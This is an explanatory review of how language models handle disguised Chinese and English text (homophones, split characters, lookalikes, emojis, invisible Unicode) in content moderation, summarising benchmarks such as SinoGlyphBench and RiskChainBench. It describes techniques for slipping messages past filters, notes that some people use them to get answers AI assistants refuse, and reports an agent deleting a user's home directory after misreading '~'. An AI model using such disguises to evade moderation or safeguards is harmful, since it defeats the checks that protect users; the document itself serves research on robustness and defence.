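# How well language models read disguised text, and whether their ability to restore it generalises

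## What is disguised text, and what does a language model receive when it reads it?

Disguised text, also called obfuscated or cloaked text in research papers, is writing that someone has altered to get past programs that read it, while keeping it understandable to people. These programs range from simple filters that check for forbidden words to large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Companies now use these models to sort messages, answer questions and operate web browsers. Spammers have altered words for as long as spam filters have existed. The practice is especially varied in Chinese, where a writer can disguise a word using its sound, its shape or its parts.

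Much disguised text is innocent. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, note that Chinese internet users write in altered forms for speed, for expressiveness and to show that they belong to a group. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, mentions numbers, symbols and emojis as ways around censorship. People also write email addresses as "name at example dot com" to hide them from programs that harvest addresses. Fraudsters and gambling sites use the same devices to get advertisements past moderation, and some people use them to try to get answers that AI assistants would otherwise refuse to give. The alteration alone is therefore poor evidence of what the writer wants.

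### One message in several disguises

In Chinese, each character stands for one syllable and usually for a unit of meaning, and writers put no spaces between words. Most characters are made of smaller parts that also appear in other characters. Pinyin, the standard way to spell Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters, marks tone with accents. For example, wēi has a level tone and wěi a dipping one, and Chinese speakers hear them as different syllables. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, ignoring tone, so many characters share a sound. Most people type by entering pinyin and picking a character from a list, so a wrong character with the right sound is a common typing error as well as a common disguise.

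WeChat is China's main messaging app, and 加微信 (jiā wēixìn), "add on WeChat", is an everyday request. Dubious advertisers also use it to move readers to a private chat. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of disguised text messages from the telecoms company China Unicom, lists several ways of hiding the phrase.

The simplest disguise is homophone substitution, which replaces a character with another that sounds the same or nearly the same. In 加薇信, the middle character is a plant name also pronounced wēi, and the reader recovers 加微信 by sounding it out. Another method substitutes a character that looks similar. 加徽信 contains 徽, "emblem", which sounds quite different (huī) but has nearly the same outline as 微. The reader recovers the phrase from the character's shape and its neighbours, since "add emblem letter" makes no sense.

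Decomposition writes one character as the separate parts it is built from. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of content moderation on Chinese with altered characters, gives the example of 加, which splits into 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). A reader who sees 力口微信 joins the two halves and reads it as 加微信. The paper also replaces the halves with カ and ロ, two signs from a Japanese syllabary that look almost the same but are unrelated in meaning.

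Letters, digits and symbols can also replace characters. Huang and colleagues list V信 and VX for WeChat, and +V for the whole phrase "add WeChat". V suggests the syllable wēi and the plus sign means "add", so the reader relies on both sound and convention. Leetspeak is similar in English, using 6 for b or 3 for e. Symbols can also be inserted between characters, as in 加-微-信, so that a search for the exact phrase fails, though a person skips the hyphens.

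Emojis in disguised text can replace words or add noise. In ➕微信, the emoji replaces a word, and the reader has to name the picture to understand the sentence. In 加😀微😀信, the faces are noise, and the reader has to recognise that they add no meaning. Some social platforms also have their own emojis, which a user enters as a short text code and the platform displays as a picture. These codes, called platform tokens, look like stray words when a program receives only the raw text. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test built around disguised messages and the websites they lead to, inserts such codes among the characters in combination with the other devices.

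In the extreme case, a human reader cannot see the disguise at all and reads the text as usual. Unicode, the international standard for computer text, includes characters that have no visible form, and a sender can scatter them through 加微信 without changing how it looks on the screen. Senders also combine devices. Huang and colleagues give the example 加-薇-信V, which uses a homophone, hyphens and a stray letter.

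Most of these disguises also exist outside Chinese. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) altered the question "What is the capital of France?" in fifteen everyday ways, including leetspeak, a stray symbol ("Fra!nce"), an added emoji and replacing "France" with its Chinese name. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets have many lookalike letters. Decomposition is the exception because it needs characters with recognisable parts, and homophones provide far fewer ways to disguise words in English than in Chinese.

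### Where disguise ends and code begins

An encoding or a cipher also hides a message from a word list. If every letter moves three places along the alphabet, "add me" becomes "dgg ph", which nobody can read without knowing the rule. Disguised text, in the sense used here, can be read without a key. The distinction matters in practice because a sender who wants thousands of strangers to respond cannot expect them to decode anything. It also matters for testing, because a model's failure to recover a message is hardly a defect if people cannot recover it either.

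The boundary is a matter of degree, and researchers have tried to measure which side of it their examples fall on. Wang and colleagues showed two people 572 altered character forms without context and asked for the originals; 99.13% of the answers were exactly right. But the researchers had already removed by hand every substitution whose source character was no longer recognisable, so the figure applies to their catalogue, not to decomposition in general. They give the counter-example of 小肚鸡肠 ("narrow-minded"), which a mechanical rule can break into so many fragments that readers struggle to recover the phrase.

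Yang and colleagues asked four native speakers to rate whole sentences from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (fully readable). Sentences that replaced simplified characters with traditional ones, the older forms still standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, averaged 4.5. Full pinyin averaged 4.4 and homophones 4.2. Split characters and pinyin initials scored lowest, at 3.5. Initials are ambiguous because "SR", for example, could stand for shēngrì ("birthday") or any other word with those two initials. All these averages are somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues discarded sentences that scored below 3.

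Slang is a borderline case. 上车, literally "get in the vehicle", can mean joining a money-making scheme. Huang and colleagues count it as a disguise, but it is spelled normally, and readers who don't already know the usage can't work out the meaning from its sound or shape.

### From characters to tokens

A computer stores text as numbers. Unicode gives each character its own number, called a code point, and an encoding such as UTF-8 turns each code point into bytes. UTF-8, which 98.3% of websites used in 2024 according to Di Cristofaro, uses one to four bytes per code point. The font then supplies the character's shape. Neither the code point nor the bytes record what a character looks like or how it sounds. The Latin "a" is U+0061, while the Cyrillic "а", which looks the same, is U+0430. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) uses this pair to show how lookalikes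 turn common words into rare or unknown units. The homophones 微 (U+5FAE) and 薇 (U+8587) share no bytes in UTF-8.

A single visible character may also consist of several code points. The emoji of a woman juggling, with medium skin tone, has five: a juggler, a skin tone, an invisible joiner, a female sign and an invisible instruction to draw the result as a picture. Di Cristofaro gave three text-analysis programs a sentence containing emojis and lookalike letters. A person would count eight words in it, but one program counted nine and the other two each counted thirteen. A filter cannot delete every invisible character, because some hold ordinary emojis together and Persian spelling needs others.

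Before a language model processes text, a component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary in which each entry has an integer, and the model uses that integer to look up the list of numbers it computes with. A common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words therefore become single tokens, while rare strings stay in pieces. GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, and GPT-4o (2024) has about 200,000. When a symbol is missing from the vocabulary, most tokenizers use its bytes instead. Some older ones insert a single "unknown" token, and the model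 then cannot tell which symbol it replaced.

The effect of a small alteration is easiest to follow in a word with two letters swapped. Altıntaş and colleagues report these divisions:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| ByT5, which works on bytes | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

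To a person, the two spellings differ only by a typo, but the first three tokenizers give them no tokens in common, and the integer for "doctor" doesn't encode the word's letters. Only the byte-based tokenizer preserves most of the original sequence, but it uses many more tokens per sentence.

Strings that look identical can be encoded entirely differently. The English word "cop" and the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, look the same on most screens, but the Russian letters are Cyrillic, so the two words share no code points or bytes. A tokenizer that keeps the characters unchanged therefore can't give them any tokens in common. Invisible characters can also split a word into more tokens. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one after every letter, which turned "the" into six tokens, one for each letter and one for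 each invisible character.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this disturbance more generally in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* by corrupting English text at random, either replacing characters or deleting whole words. At the same rate of corruption, replacing characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the neighbouring ones unchanged, whereas one wrong letter makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word again. Each tokenizer does this differently, so models also differ more from one another under character noise. Across 18 language models, the spread in the stability of their predictions was 4.8% for character noise and 2.0% for deleted words. Testing one model on disguised spelling is therefore a weaker guide to how another will perform than testing it on missing words would be. But Tao and colleagues also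 found that when the tokens are disturbed equally, deleting a content word still shifts a model's internal representation more than misspelling one.

### Different tokens need not mean a lost message

Serbian offers a clean test of whether a model can understand text that reaches it as unfamiliar tokens, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one into the other without changing the meaning. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) gave Gemma models 30 sentences in both scripts, along with paraphrases and unrelated sentences. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence share no tokens. Karne used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to measure the share of active features that two inputs had in common, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

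The same sentence in two scripts scored 0.58 (0.50 in the smallest model and 0.65 in the largest), a paraphrase within one script about 0.54, and unrelated sentences in two scripts 0.28. So a model can represent two wholly different token sequences in much the same way. But Serbian readers use both scripts regularly, and any large training collection will contain plenty of each. The result shows that training can connect two written forms, but leaves open how a model handles a newly invented one.

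Altıntaş and colleagues come closer to that situation. They trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and asked them easy multiple-choice questions in plain and altered spelling. On average, the models lost 11% of their plain-spelling accuracy when the English questions contained lookalike letters, and 24% when an emoji replaced a word. Invisible characters caused no average loss in Chinese but a 24% loss in Persian. Pinyin caused the largest loss among these, 49% with tone marks and 60% without. Without tone marks, the models answered roughly 37% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

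The amount of disturbance alone does not easily explain that ordering. Pinyin is regular, schoolchildren learn it, and Yang and colleagues' raters found it among the easiest forms to read. But Altıntaş and colleagues point out that it is rare in training data, which seems the better explanation. Decorative Unicode letters (circled or double-lined) show a similar pattern. The average loss on them was 59%, but it was only 9% for the one tokenizer that first converts them to plain letters, a step called normalisation.

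Stronger models do better, at least with some disguises. Zhuo and colleagues wanted to know whether invisible characters would discourage students from pasting exam questions into an AI system. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. With one invisible character after each visible one, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open model, fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and with three it fell to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through problems at length before answering, fell from 94.4% to 88.5% and then to 70.6%, so the method was already an unreliable deterrent in 2025.

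Invisible characters both split words into letters and add noise between them. Zhuo and colleagues also tested the effect of splitting alone by feeding in the same problems letter by letter, without any noise. Qwen3-32B dropped only from 95.6% to 93.0%, while the smallest model in the family, with 0.6 billion parameters, dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%. Splitting words into letters therefore hinders small models in this family much more than larger ones.

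This seems to conflict with Altıntaş and colleagues, who found that size made little difference and that the tokenizer mattered most. But they compared models only up to 7 billion parameters, and those models picked the most likely answer without reasoning first, so the two studies are less comparable than their conclusions suggest. The evidence on Qwen3 and DeepSeek is probably more relevant to the large models in use in late 2026, but it concerns a single mechanical pattern that repeats after every letter. A homophone has no such pattern. The token for 薇 is an ordinary token, and anything a model can do with the character's sound has to come from training.

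### Four tasks, and what robustness means

"Reading" disguised text covers at least four tasks. Detection means noticing that 加薇信 has been altered. Restoration means recovering the plain message, 加微信. Classification means deciding what kind of message it is, such as an ordinary request or the start of a fraud. Acting means doing something based on the message, such as blocking the sender or opening a web address.

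Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. A model may flag a message only because it looks odd, without interpreting its content. This could lead it to flag ordinary messages, since those that Huang and colleagues collected from real traffic also contain typing errors and unusual character variants. Restoring "add on WeChat" perfectly does not establish whether the sender is a relative or a scammer. If a message contains a web address, one wrong character in the restored address leads to a different site or to none, even if the rest of the restoration is excellent.

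Studies divide these tasks differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Huang and colleagues train a model to mark the altered passages, name the type of disguise, restore the text and classify it, but in use the model outputs only the category. Wang and colleagues ask for the visible form, the recovered message and the judgement as separate answers, to find where a mistake began. Liu and colleagues also have a model act on what it reads. It first restores a message and the address in it, and then, as a separate task, explores the correct website and judges whether the site breaks the rules.

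Robustness here means giving the same answer when the meaning is the same. If f(x) is a model's answer to message x, and t is an alteration that preserves the meaning, then the model is robust to t on that message when f(t(x)) = f(x). A robust model can still be wrong. For example, a model that calls every message harmless is completely robust but useless. Deciding whether an alteration preserves the meaning also takes some judgement, since adding a smiling emoji to a complaint can turn it into a joke.

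The definition leaves open who chooses t. Ayadi and colleagues chose their fifteen alterations because they occur in ordinary typing, and they point out that earlier work had used many of the same ones in attacks. A test with a fixed list like this measures how often the answer holds, averaged over the chosen messages and alterations. A sender trying to get past a filter needs only one alteration that works, and can keep trying until one does. Suppose a filter catches 95% of disguised messages on a fixed test. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, twenty attempts would give the sender a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, which can help the sender further, because a disguise that has passed once will often pass again and can go out to everybody on the sender's mailing list. A high average on a fixed test is therefore good evidence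 about typing errors and old tricks, but much weaker evidence about a sender who is watching what gets through.

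## How much does disguise change a model's judgement of the same message?

Researchers can measure the effect of a disguise by giving a model the same message in plain and disguised form and comparing the answers. Wang and colleagues did this for Chinese content moderation. They took 980 messages from three existing collections of offensive and ordinary posts and disguised each in two ways, by decomposition and by swapping parts of characters for lookalikes from other scripts, such as カロ for 加. They tested 12 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Each comparison kept the model, instructions and input format the same, so only the characters differed. Repeating the comparison for each message across many combinations of model, instructions and format produced 176,916 pairs.

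The models had to choose one of four labels. "Hostile" means an attack on people for belonging to a group, such as a nationality or a gender. "Abusive" covers insults, threats and harassment that don't depend on group membership. "Benign" covers everything harmless, including posts that quote offensive language to criticise it. "Context-dependent" covers messages whose meaning or target can't be determined. To decide whether a moderator should act, Wang and colleagues count hostile and abusive messages as harmful and the rest as needing no action.

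The experiments also varied which part of each message was disguised. Annotators marked the key words in each message, the short stretches that decide its label. In 哪来的傻杯, roughly "where did this idiot come from?", the key word is the insult 傻杯. Decomposing only the key word gives 哪来的傻木不, decomposing only the surroundings gives 口那来的傻杯, and decomposing both gives 口那来的傻木不.

| Where the disguise falls | Fall in accuracy | Retention |
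|---|---|---|
| Key words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Surroundings only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| All pairs together | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

Accuracy is the share of messages given the correct label out of four. Retention is the share of messages a model judged correctly in plain text that it also judged correctly in disguised text. Across all pairs, the share of harmful messages the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points after disguise, and the share of other messages they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. When both the key words and the surrounding text were disguised, the share of harmful messages missed rose by 12.5 points.

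Disguising the key words reduced accuracy more than disguising the surrounding text did. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of altered characters, the gap only narrowed from 2.0 to 1.8 points. But the models still lost 18.4% of their correct decisions when the insult itself was left undisguised. False alarms rose almost as much when only the surrounding text was disguised (4.8 points) as when only the key words were (5.1). One plausible reason is that odd-looking text anywhere in a message makes a model more likely to flag it.

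### How a five-point fall hides a larger loss

The 5.0-point fall in accuracy and the loss of 24.3% of correct decisions describe the same answers. Accuracy measures only how many answers are right, not which ones, so any wrong answers that become right under disguise offset part of the loss. If a is the accuracy on plain text, r the retention, and g the share of wrong answers that turn right under disguise, then accuracy on the disguised text is ar + (1 − a)g.

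The results that Wang and colleagues give for each label imply that the models judged about 50.3% of the plain messages correctly, or 503 out of 1,000 pairs. When the messages were disguised, 381 of those answers stayed correct and 122 became wrong. Another 72 answers went from wrong to right, about one in seven of those that had been wrong. That leaves 453 correct answers, a net fall of 50. Disguise therefore changed whether the answer was correct in 19.4% of pairs, but a platform that tracked only overall accuracy would see a drop of 5 percentage points, about a quarter of that.

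The same thing happens when the models start with higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues also used a strict panel of 157 messages, chosen so that the key words and the surrounding text had equal numbers of characters that could be altered. When the models received these messages as text with ordinary instructions, they averaged 65.1% accuracy on the plain versions. For decomposition, retention was 83.6% and accuracy on the disguised versions was 60.0%. Of every 100 messages, the models judged about 65 correctly in plain form. With the disguise, they lost 11 of those and gained 6 others, so the net fall was again about five.

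Disguising a message sometimes corrects a model's answer, and one source of these gains is visible in the results by label. Accuracy on the context-dependent messages rose from 5.9% in plain form to 10.1% under disguise. A model that can't make out a message has good reason to call it unclear, and "unclear" is the correct label for these messages. Such gains offset real losses in the average without reflecting better understanding.

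The starting accuracy of 50.3% is low. Hostile messages make up 49% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "hostile" would have done almost as well. The models agreed with the reference label on 89.4% of plain benign messages, but on only 51.2% of hostile ones and 29.6% of abusive ones. The labels may account for part of that gap.

### How much of the change comes from the disguise

A model can also change its answer when the message stays the same. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but commercial services can still return different answers to identical requests. They report no second run on the plain text, so it is uncertain how many of the lost decisions would have changed without the disguise.

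This problem should have little effect on the fall in accuracy, because random changes in a second run on plain text should add about as many correct answers as they remove. It affects retention more, because retention counts only the losses, so any randomness lowers it.

The comparison between key words and surroundings puts a rough upper limit on the effect of random variation. The models lost 18.4% of their correct decisions when only the surroundings changed, and random variation can hardly account for more than that, since it should affect all the pairs about equally. They lost 31.7% when the disguise covered the whole message, so at least 13 points of that loss probably come from the disguise. The limit is tighter for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 98.1% of its correct decisions on the strict panel even with whole messages decomposed, so random variation can have had very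 little effect on it. A plain rerun would have shown how much random variation affected the other eleven models.

The labels are another reason for doubt. Two annotators independently labelled all 980 messages, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.333, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.462 on a subset of 100 messages that were audited more fully. The team then reviewed the disagreements and settled on final labels, but this didn't make the ambiguous messages any clearer.

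People who can identify the characters may still disagree about whether a message is hostile, abusive or neither, so this does not necessarily conflict with the 99.13% of altered characters that people restored correctly. That recovery rate supports the claim that the information was still there for a reader, but it is weak evidence of how consistently people would judge the disguised messages. The test used isolated characters, and Wang and colleagues did not ask anyone to label the same message in both plain and disguised form, so there is no human retention figure to compare with 75.7%. A human figure would probably also fall short of 100%, given how much the annotators differed on plain text.

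Low agreement damages the accuracy scores more than the paired comparison, because a doubtful label applies equally to both versions of a message. It still affects the comparison somewhat, because borderline messages are the easiest to tip from one label to another, so a collection with many of them will show more changed decisions than one of clear cases. Some of the "plain" versions were also already disguised. The insult 傻杯, for example, is a near-homophone of something ruder and comes from PCR-ToxiCN, a collection of posts that people had disguised by sound. For such messages, the experiment measures the effect of adding a second disguise.

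### Text, pictures and warnings

Since these disguises rely on appearance, it might help to show the model a picture of the message. Ten of the 12 models accept images, and Wang and colleagues also gave them the strict panel in that form. Average retention was higher with images than with text for lookalikes from other scripts (80.7% against 76.2%), but lower for decomposition (78.1% against 83.6%). Leaving out the two DeepSeek models, which take only text, changes the text averages only slightly, to 76.1% and 82.7%, so they don't explain the difference.

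A likely explanation is that models, like people, can see that カロ resembles 加 in a picture, but the resemblance is lost when the text is converted to tokens. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of disguised messages and favoured the lookalike version in 148 and the decomposed version in 20, with the rest undecided. The models had less trouble with the lookalike version than with the decomposed one when given pictures, but more trouble when given text. Models can also misread pictures. In one decomposed message, GPT-5.5 misread several of the parts, lost a piece of the key phrase and judged a hostile message to be context-dependent.

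Telling the models to expect disguised text helped only a little on average. A warning that listed common tricks and stated that disguise is not in itself a violation raised average retention by 1.0 to 1.5 points, depending on the disguise and the format. Some individual results changed much more, in both directions. With the warning, GPT-5.5 kept 76.8% of its correct decisions, up from 66.7%, when lookalikes covered the whole message, but its retention on decomposed key words fell from 93.8% to 82.9%. For two models from the Intern family, worked examples of split characters raised retention on fully decomposed text from 67.0% to 72.4%, while the general warning alone raised it to 78.0%.

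The choice of model affected retention far more than the warning or the format did. With lookalikes throughout the text and no warning, retention ranged from 43.3% for Intern-S1-Pro to 91.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a platform can learn little about its own model from an average over 12 models.

### Right answers from wrong readings

Wang and colleagues had the models give their reading, the recovered message and the label separately, so they could classify each answer by the first step at which it departed too far from the reference. On disguised messages, 24.8% of answers first went wrong at reading the visible characters, 12.0% at recovering the message and 32.8% at judging it. Another 30.4% were right throughout, and 0.1% were unusable. These shares depend on how strictly the texts are compared. With the loosest thresholds, 16.7% of answers were reading errors and 38.9% were judgement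 errors, compared with 33.8% and 26.5% with the tightest.

Each kind of error can produce the same harm. GPT-5.5 read one decomposed message well enough but rebuilt 药娘, slang for trans women who take hormones, as 养女人 ("raise women"). This removed the derogatory sense, and the model labelled the message benign. Judgement errors are harder to attribute to disguise, because the breakdown covers only the disguised versions. The models also mislabelled about half of the plain messages, so many of these errors would have occurred without any disguise.

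The final label was correct for about 45.3% of the disguised messages, but only 30.4% of answers were right at every step. So roughly a third of the correct labels followed a faulty reading or recovery. Some of those faults must be trivial, such as a missing character that leaves the meaning intact. Others suggest that a model can reach the right label from a few surviving words, or just because the text looks suspicious.

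Yang and colleagues tested that possibility more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it a little further) on ten examples of disguised toxic Chinese. Its detection of toxic messages rose from 59.0% to 98.1% for split characters and from 73.5% to 95.1% for emojis. Measuring only detection would have hidden a large rise in false alarms, from 2.7% to 30.6% of harmless messages. One of these was a message, written partly in emojis, admiring somebody who runs five kilometres a day. Native speakers checked whether the fine-tuned model understood the disguises and found misinterpretation rates of 74% for split characters and 43% for emojis.

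### Emojis

Wang and colleagues left emojis out, so the evidence on them comes from other, mostly older work. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, on short English statements. The tool recognised sentences such as "I hate…" as hateful 98% of the time when they named their target in words, but only 14% of the time when an emoji stood for the target. When emojis replaced both the target and the threat or insult, it recognised none of the sentences as hateful.

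In the same test, the tool caught 94% of threats in which a weapon emoji replaced a violent verb. But when Kirk and colleagues swapped in a friendly emoji, which made the sentence harmless, it still flagged 80% of them. It was evidently reacting to the mention of the group and largely ignoring the emoji. Much of the weakness came from a lack of training data. When the researchers added about 2,000 emoji examples to another model's training, its F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on difficult emoji messages and barely changed on ordinary text.

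Large language models scored much higher before the text was disguised. For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters with homophones or emojis. Where no emoji matched a word's meaning, their program chose one that matched its sound, such as a picture of grass (草, cǎo) for a swear word pronounced almost the same way. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive sentences. The score for a simple list of offensive words fell from 0.300 to 0.003 on the homophones. GPT-4o's score, with instructions in Chinese, fell only from 0.796 to 0.727 on homophones and to 0.754 on emojis.

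With instructions in English, however, GPT-4o fell from 0.764 to 0.621 on the emoji sentences, a loss more than three times as large. The sentences were identical, so the size of the "emoji effect" depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the task. Xiao and colleagues also supplied the pinyin next to the text to help the models recognise the homophones. They concluded that this made performance worse, which is true of most of the smaller models' results. But GPT-4o improved slightly on the homophones, from 0.727 to 0.741, while losing more than that on the plain sentences.

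In 2025, Yang and colleagues compared emojis with seven other disguises. The table shows the average share of toxic messages that their nine models detected when instructed in Chinese, and the readability scores from their human raters.

| Disguise | Readability (1 to 5) | Toxic messages detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | not rated | 86.2% |
| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 89.7% |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 79.4% |
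| Homophones | 4.2 | 51.3% |
| Emojis | 3.9 | 73.6% |
| Characters in the wrong order | 3.8 | 77.5% |
| Similar-looking characters | 3.7 | 69.3% |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 69.4% |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 56.5% |

Emojis reduced detection by about 13 points, a moderate effect compared with the other disguises. Homophones reduced it by 35 points, although people found them easier to read than emojis, so how hard a disguise is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Emojis lowered detection by less than half a point for Qwen-turbo but by almost 24 points for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o again did worse with instructions in English, detecting 46.1% of the emoji messages, compared with 73.3% with instructions in Chinese.

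Both Chinese studies used split characters, which seem to have done more harm in the 2025 study. Detection fell by 17 points there, whereas misses rose by 12.5 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment, even though whole messages were disguised. Newer models may partly explain the difference. But Wang and colleagues also kept only substitutions that people could recognise, and the two studies used different messages and labels, so the comparison can't show how much models have improved.

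In all these tests, an emoji replaces something the writer could have put into words. An emoji can also make a message offensive when the words alone would not be. *The Hidden Language of Harm* (2025) describes a moderation system, built on language models, that found an implied racial insult in a tweet combining the word "tacos" with an emoji. A model has to do more than identify the emoji to understand such a message, and there may be no plain original to restore.

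### Harmless tasks

The effect of disguise is hard to study on moderation tasks because the right answer is often debatable. Tasks with a definite answer avoid that problem, and they also show how unusual characters affect users who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

*False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied emoticons typed with ordinary keyboard characters, such as :-) or a friendly ~ at the end of a sentence. Programming languages use many of the same characters. In one example, a user asked an AI agent running on GPT-4.1-mini to create a temporary directory, run some tests and then delete the directory, ending the last request with "~". On Unix systems, ~ is shorthand for the user's home directory, and the agent issued a command to delete the home directory, with all the user's files in it, instead of the temporary one.

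One study built 3,757 coding requests that ended in an emoticon and gave each one to six models five times. On average, 38.6% of the answers did something other than what the user had asked, with rates ranging from 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.8% for GLM-4.6. More than 90% of these wrong answers were valid code, so a syntax check would not have caught them. The two best models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder, asked the user what the emoticon meant more often than the others did.

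Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose emoticons that resemble code, and requests where a misreading could do serious harm, so the 38.6% doesn't estimate how often emoticons cause trouble in everyday use. It also counts any command that functions differently from the correct one, even if the emoticon didn't cause the difference. Still, these errors involve reading a meaning into a symbol that the writer never intended, which is the opposite of the error in moderation, where a model misses the meaning behind a strange symbol.

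Lookalike characters can cause an error that is harder to notice. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, wanted to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. Simply swapping characters for lookalikes did not work, because ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a well-known textbook question even when nearly every character had changed and people struggled to read it. But when the question left out a word and said "a nonzero number", the models answered as if it said "a nonzero rational number", as it does in the textbooks.

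The researchers exploited this habit to mislead the models. A classic puzzle asks how to measure four gallons with an eight-gallon jug and two smaller ones. They replaced the 8 with an unusual character that a person would read as a 6, but Gemini still solved the familiar eight-gallon version. In a problem about adding fractions, replacing all four 1s with a character resembling 7 was less effective at misleading the models than replacing only one. ChatGPT took the four identical symbols for π and carried the symbol correctly through the algebra, but when there was only one, it assumed the symbol was a display error and solved the standard problem. A heavier disguise can therefore be easier to handle, at least when it is consistent, although in the Chinese moderation test disguising more of the message always reduced performance on average.

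Alexander and colleagues report that they eventually misled the models on all 69 text-only questions, in an average of 1.54 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini. They reworded questions where necessary and kept trying until a model failed, so the result shows that a successful alteration is easy to find, but not how often an arbitrary one would succeed. They also do not name the model versions.

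Random noise is a gentler test and has milder effects. Ayadi and colleagues applied their fifteen everyday alterations to trivia questions, mainly to study quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each of its parameters with fewer bits. Companies that check large volumes of messages have reason to use compressed models, so it matters whether compression makes them more fragile. At 4 bits per parameter, down from the usual 16, compressed versions of Llama-3-8B answered altered questions about as accurately as the full model. For a given amount of storage, a larger model at 4 bits did better than a smaller one at full precision. Compression to 2 bits was generally harmful.

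The paper goes further and concludes that quantisation makes models more robust. This conclusion rests mainly on the models' uncertainty, which in some of the compressed models better predicted whether an answer was right, and much less on the answers themselves. For moderation, the finding offers some reassurance about typing errors and stray emojis, but not about someone who picks the one digit or homophone that the model will get wrong.

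## How well can models restore a disguised message and the web address in it?

A model can sometimes label a disguised message correctly after recognising only a few of its words. To restore the message, however, it has to write out the whole message undisguised, including any web address. RiskChainBench, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, tests how well models restore messages and, in a separate part, how well they judge websites.

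### Building the test messages

For the message part, Liu and colleagues created 600 messages instead of using real posts. Each message directs the reader to a web address, and a program disguised each one in six ways, giving 3,600 test items. The first recipe replaces characters with others that sound alike. The second puts easily confused characters into the address itself. The third alters words and scatters platform tokens through the text. The fourth breaks the address over a few lines. The fifth writes the address vertically, splitting it only between complete visible characters so that emoji stay intact. The sixth combines several devices in one message.

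Liu and colleagues used genuine platform tokens, copying 80 from EmojiAll, an online emoji catalogue, and 12 from the video site Bilibili. They drew up their own list of homophones and checked the pronunciations with a program that converts characters to pinyin.

The program records every edit, so it can reverse the edits and recover the original message exactly. Each test item therefore has one definite answer, but a reader without the record may not be able to find it. For example, 他 ("he"), 她 ("she") and 它 ("it") are all pronounced tā. If a disguise replaces one of them with some other character pronounced tā, the reader can't tell from the sound alone which one the sender wrote. The main results include no human scores, so it is uncertain how close to 100% a careful person would come. But the best model restored 95.2% of the addresses, so at least that many contained enough information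 to be restored.

All the addresses are invented, so the benchmark doesn't advertise real gambling or fraud sites. They end in .test, which internet standards reserve for testing, so nobody can register one and no model can have seen the site before. Each has three parts separated by dots, in the form moss.kelvin7.test, with no "https://" before it and no page name after it. This makes them simpler than many real addresses, which can continue with a long string of folders and codes.

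A model receives only the disguised text and cannot look anything up. It has to return the plain message, the sender's purpose (what the message tells the reader to do) and a list of possible web addresses with the most likely first. An answer that fails for technical reasons, such as being malformed, stays in the total and lowers the score.

### Three ways to score a restoration

The character error rate uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. If m is an original message, r is the model's restoration of it, and |m| is the number of characters in m, then

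character error rate = sum of edit distances between r and m ÷ sum of |m|

where both sums run over all 3,600 items. Long messages therefore count for more than short ones. The other two scores are simple proportions:

address accuracy = items whose first-listed address leads to the right website ÷ 3,600

full reconstruction = items with the exact message, the right purpose and the right address ÷ 3,600

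An item can't count as fully reconstructed without the right address, so full reconstruction is never higher than address accuracy.

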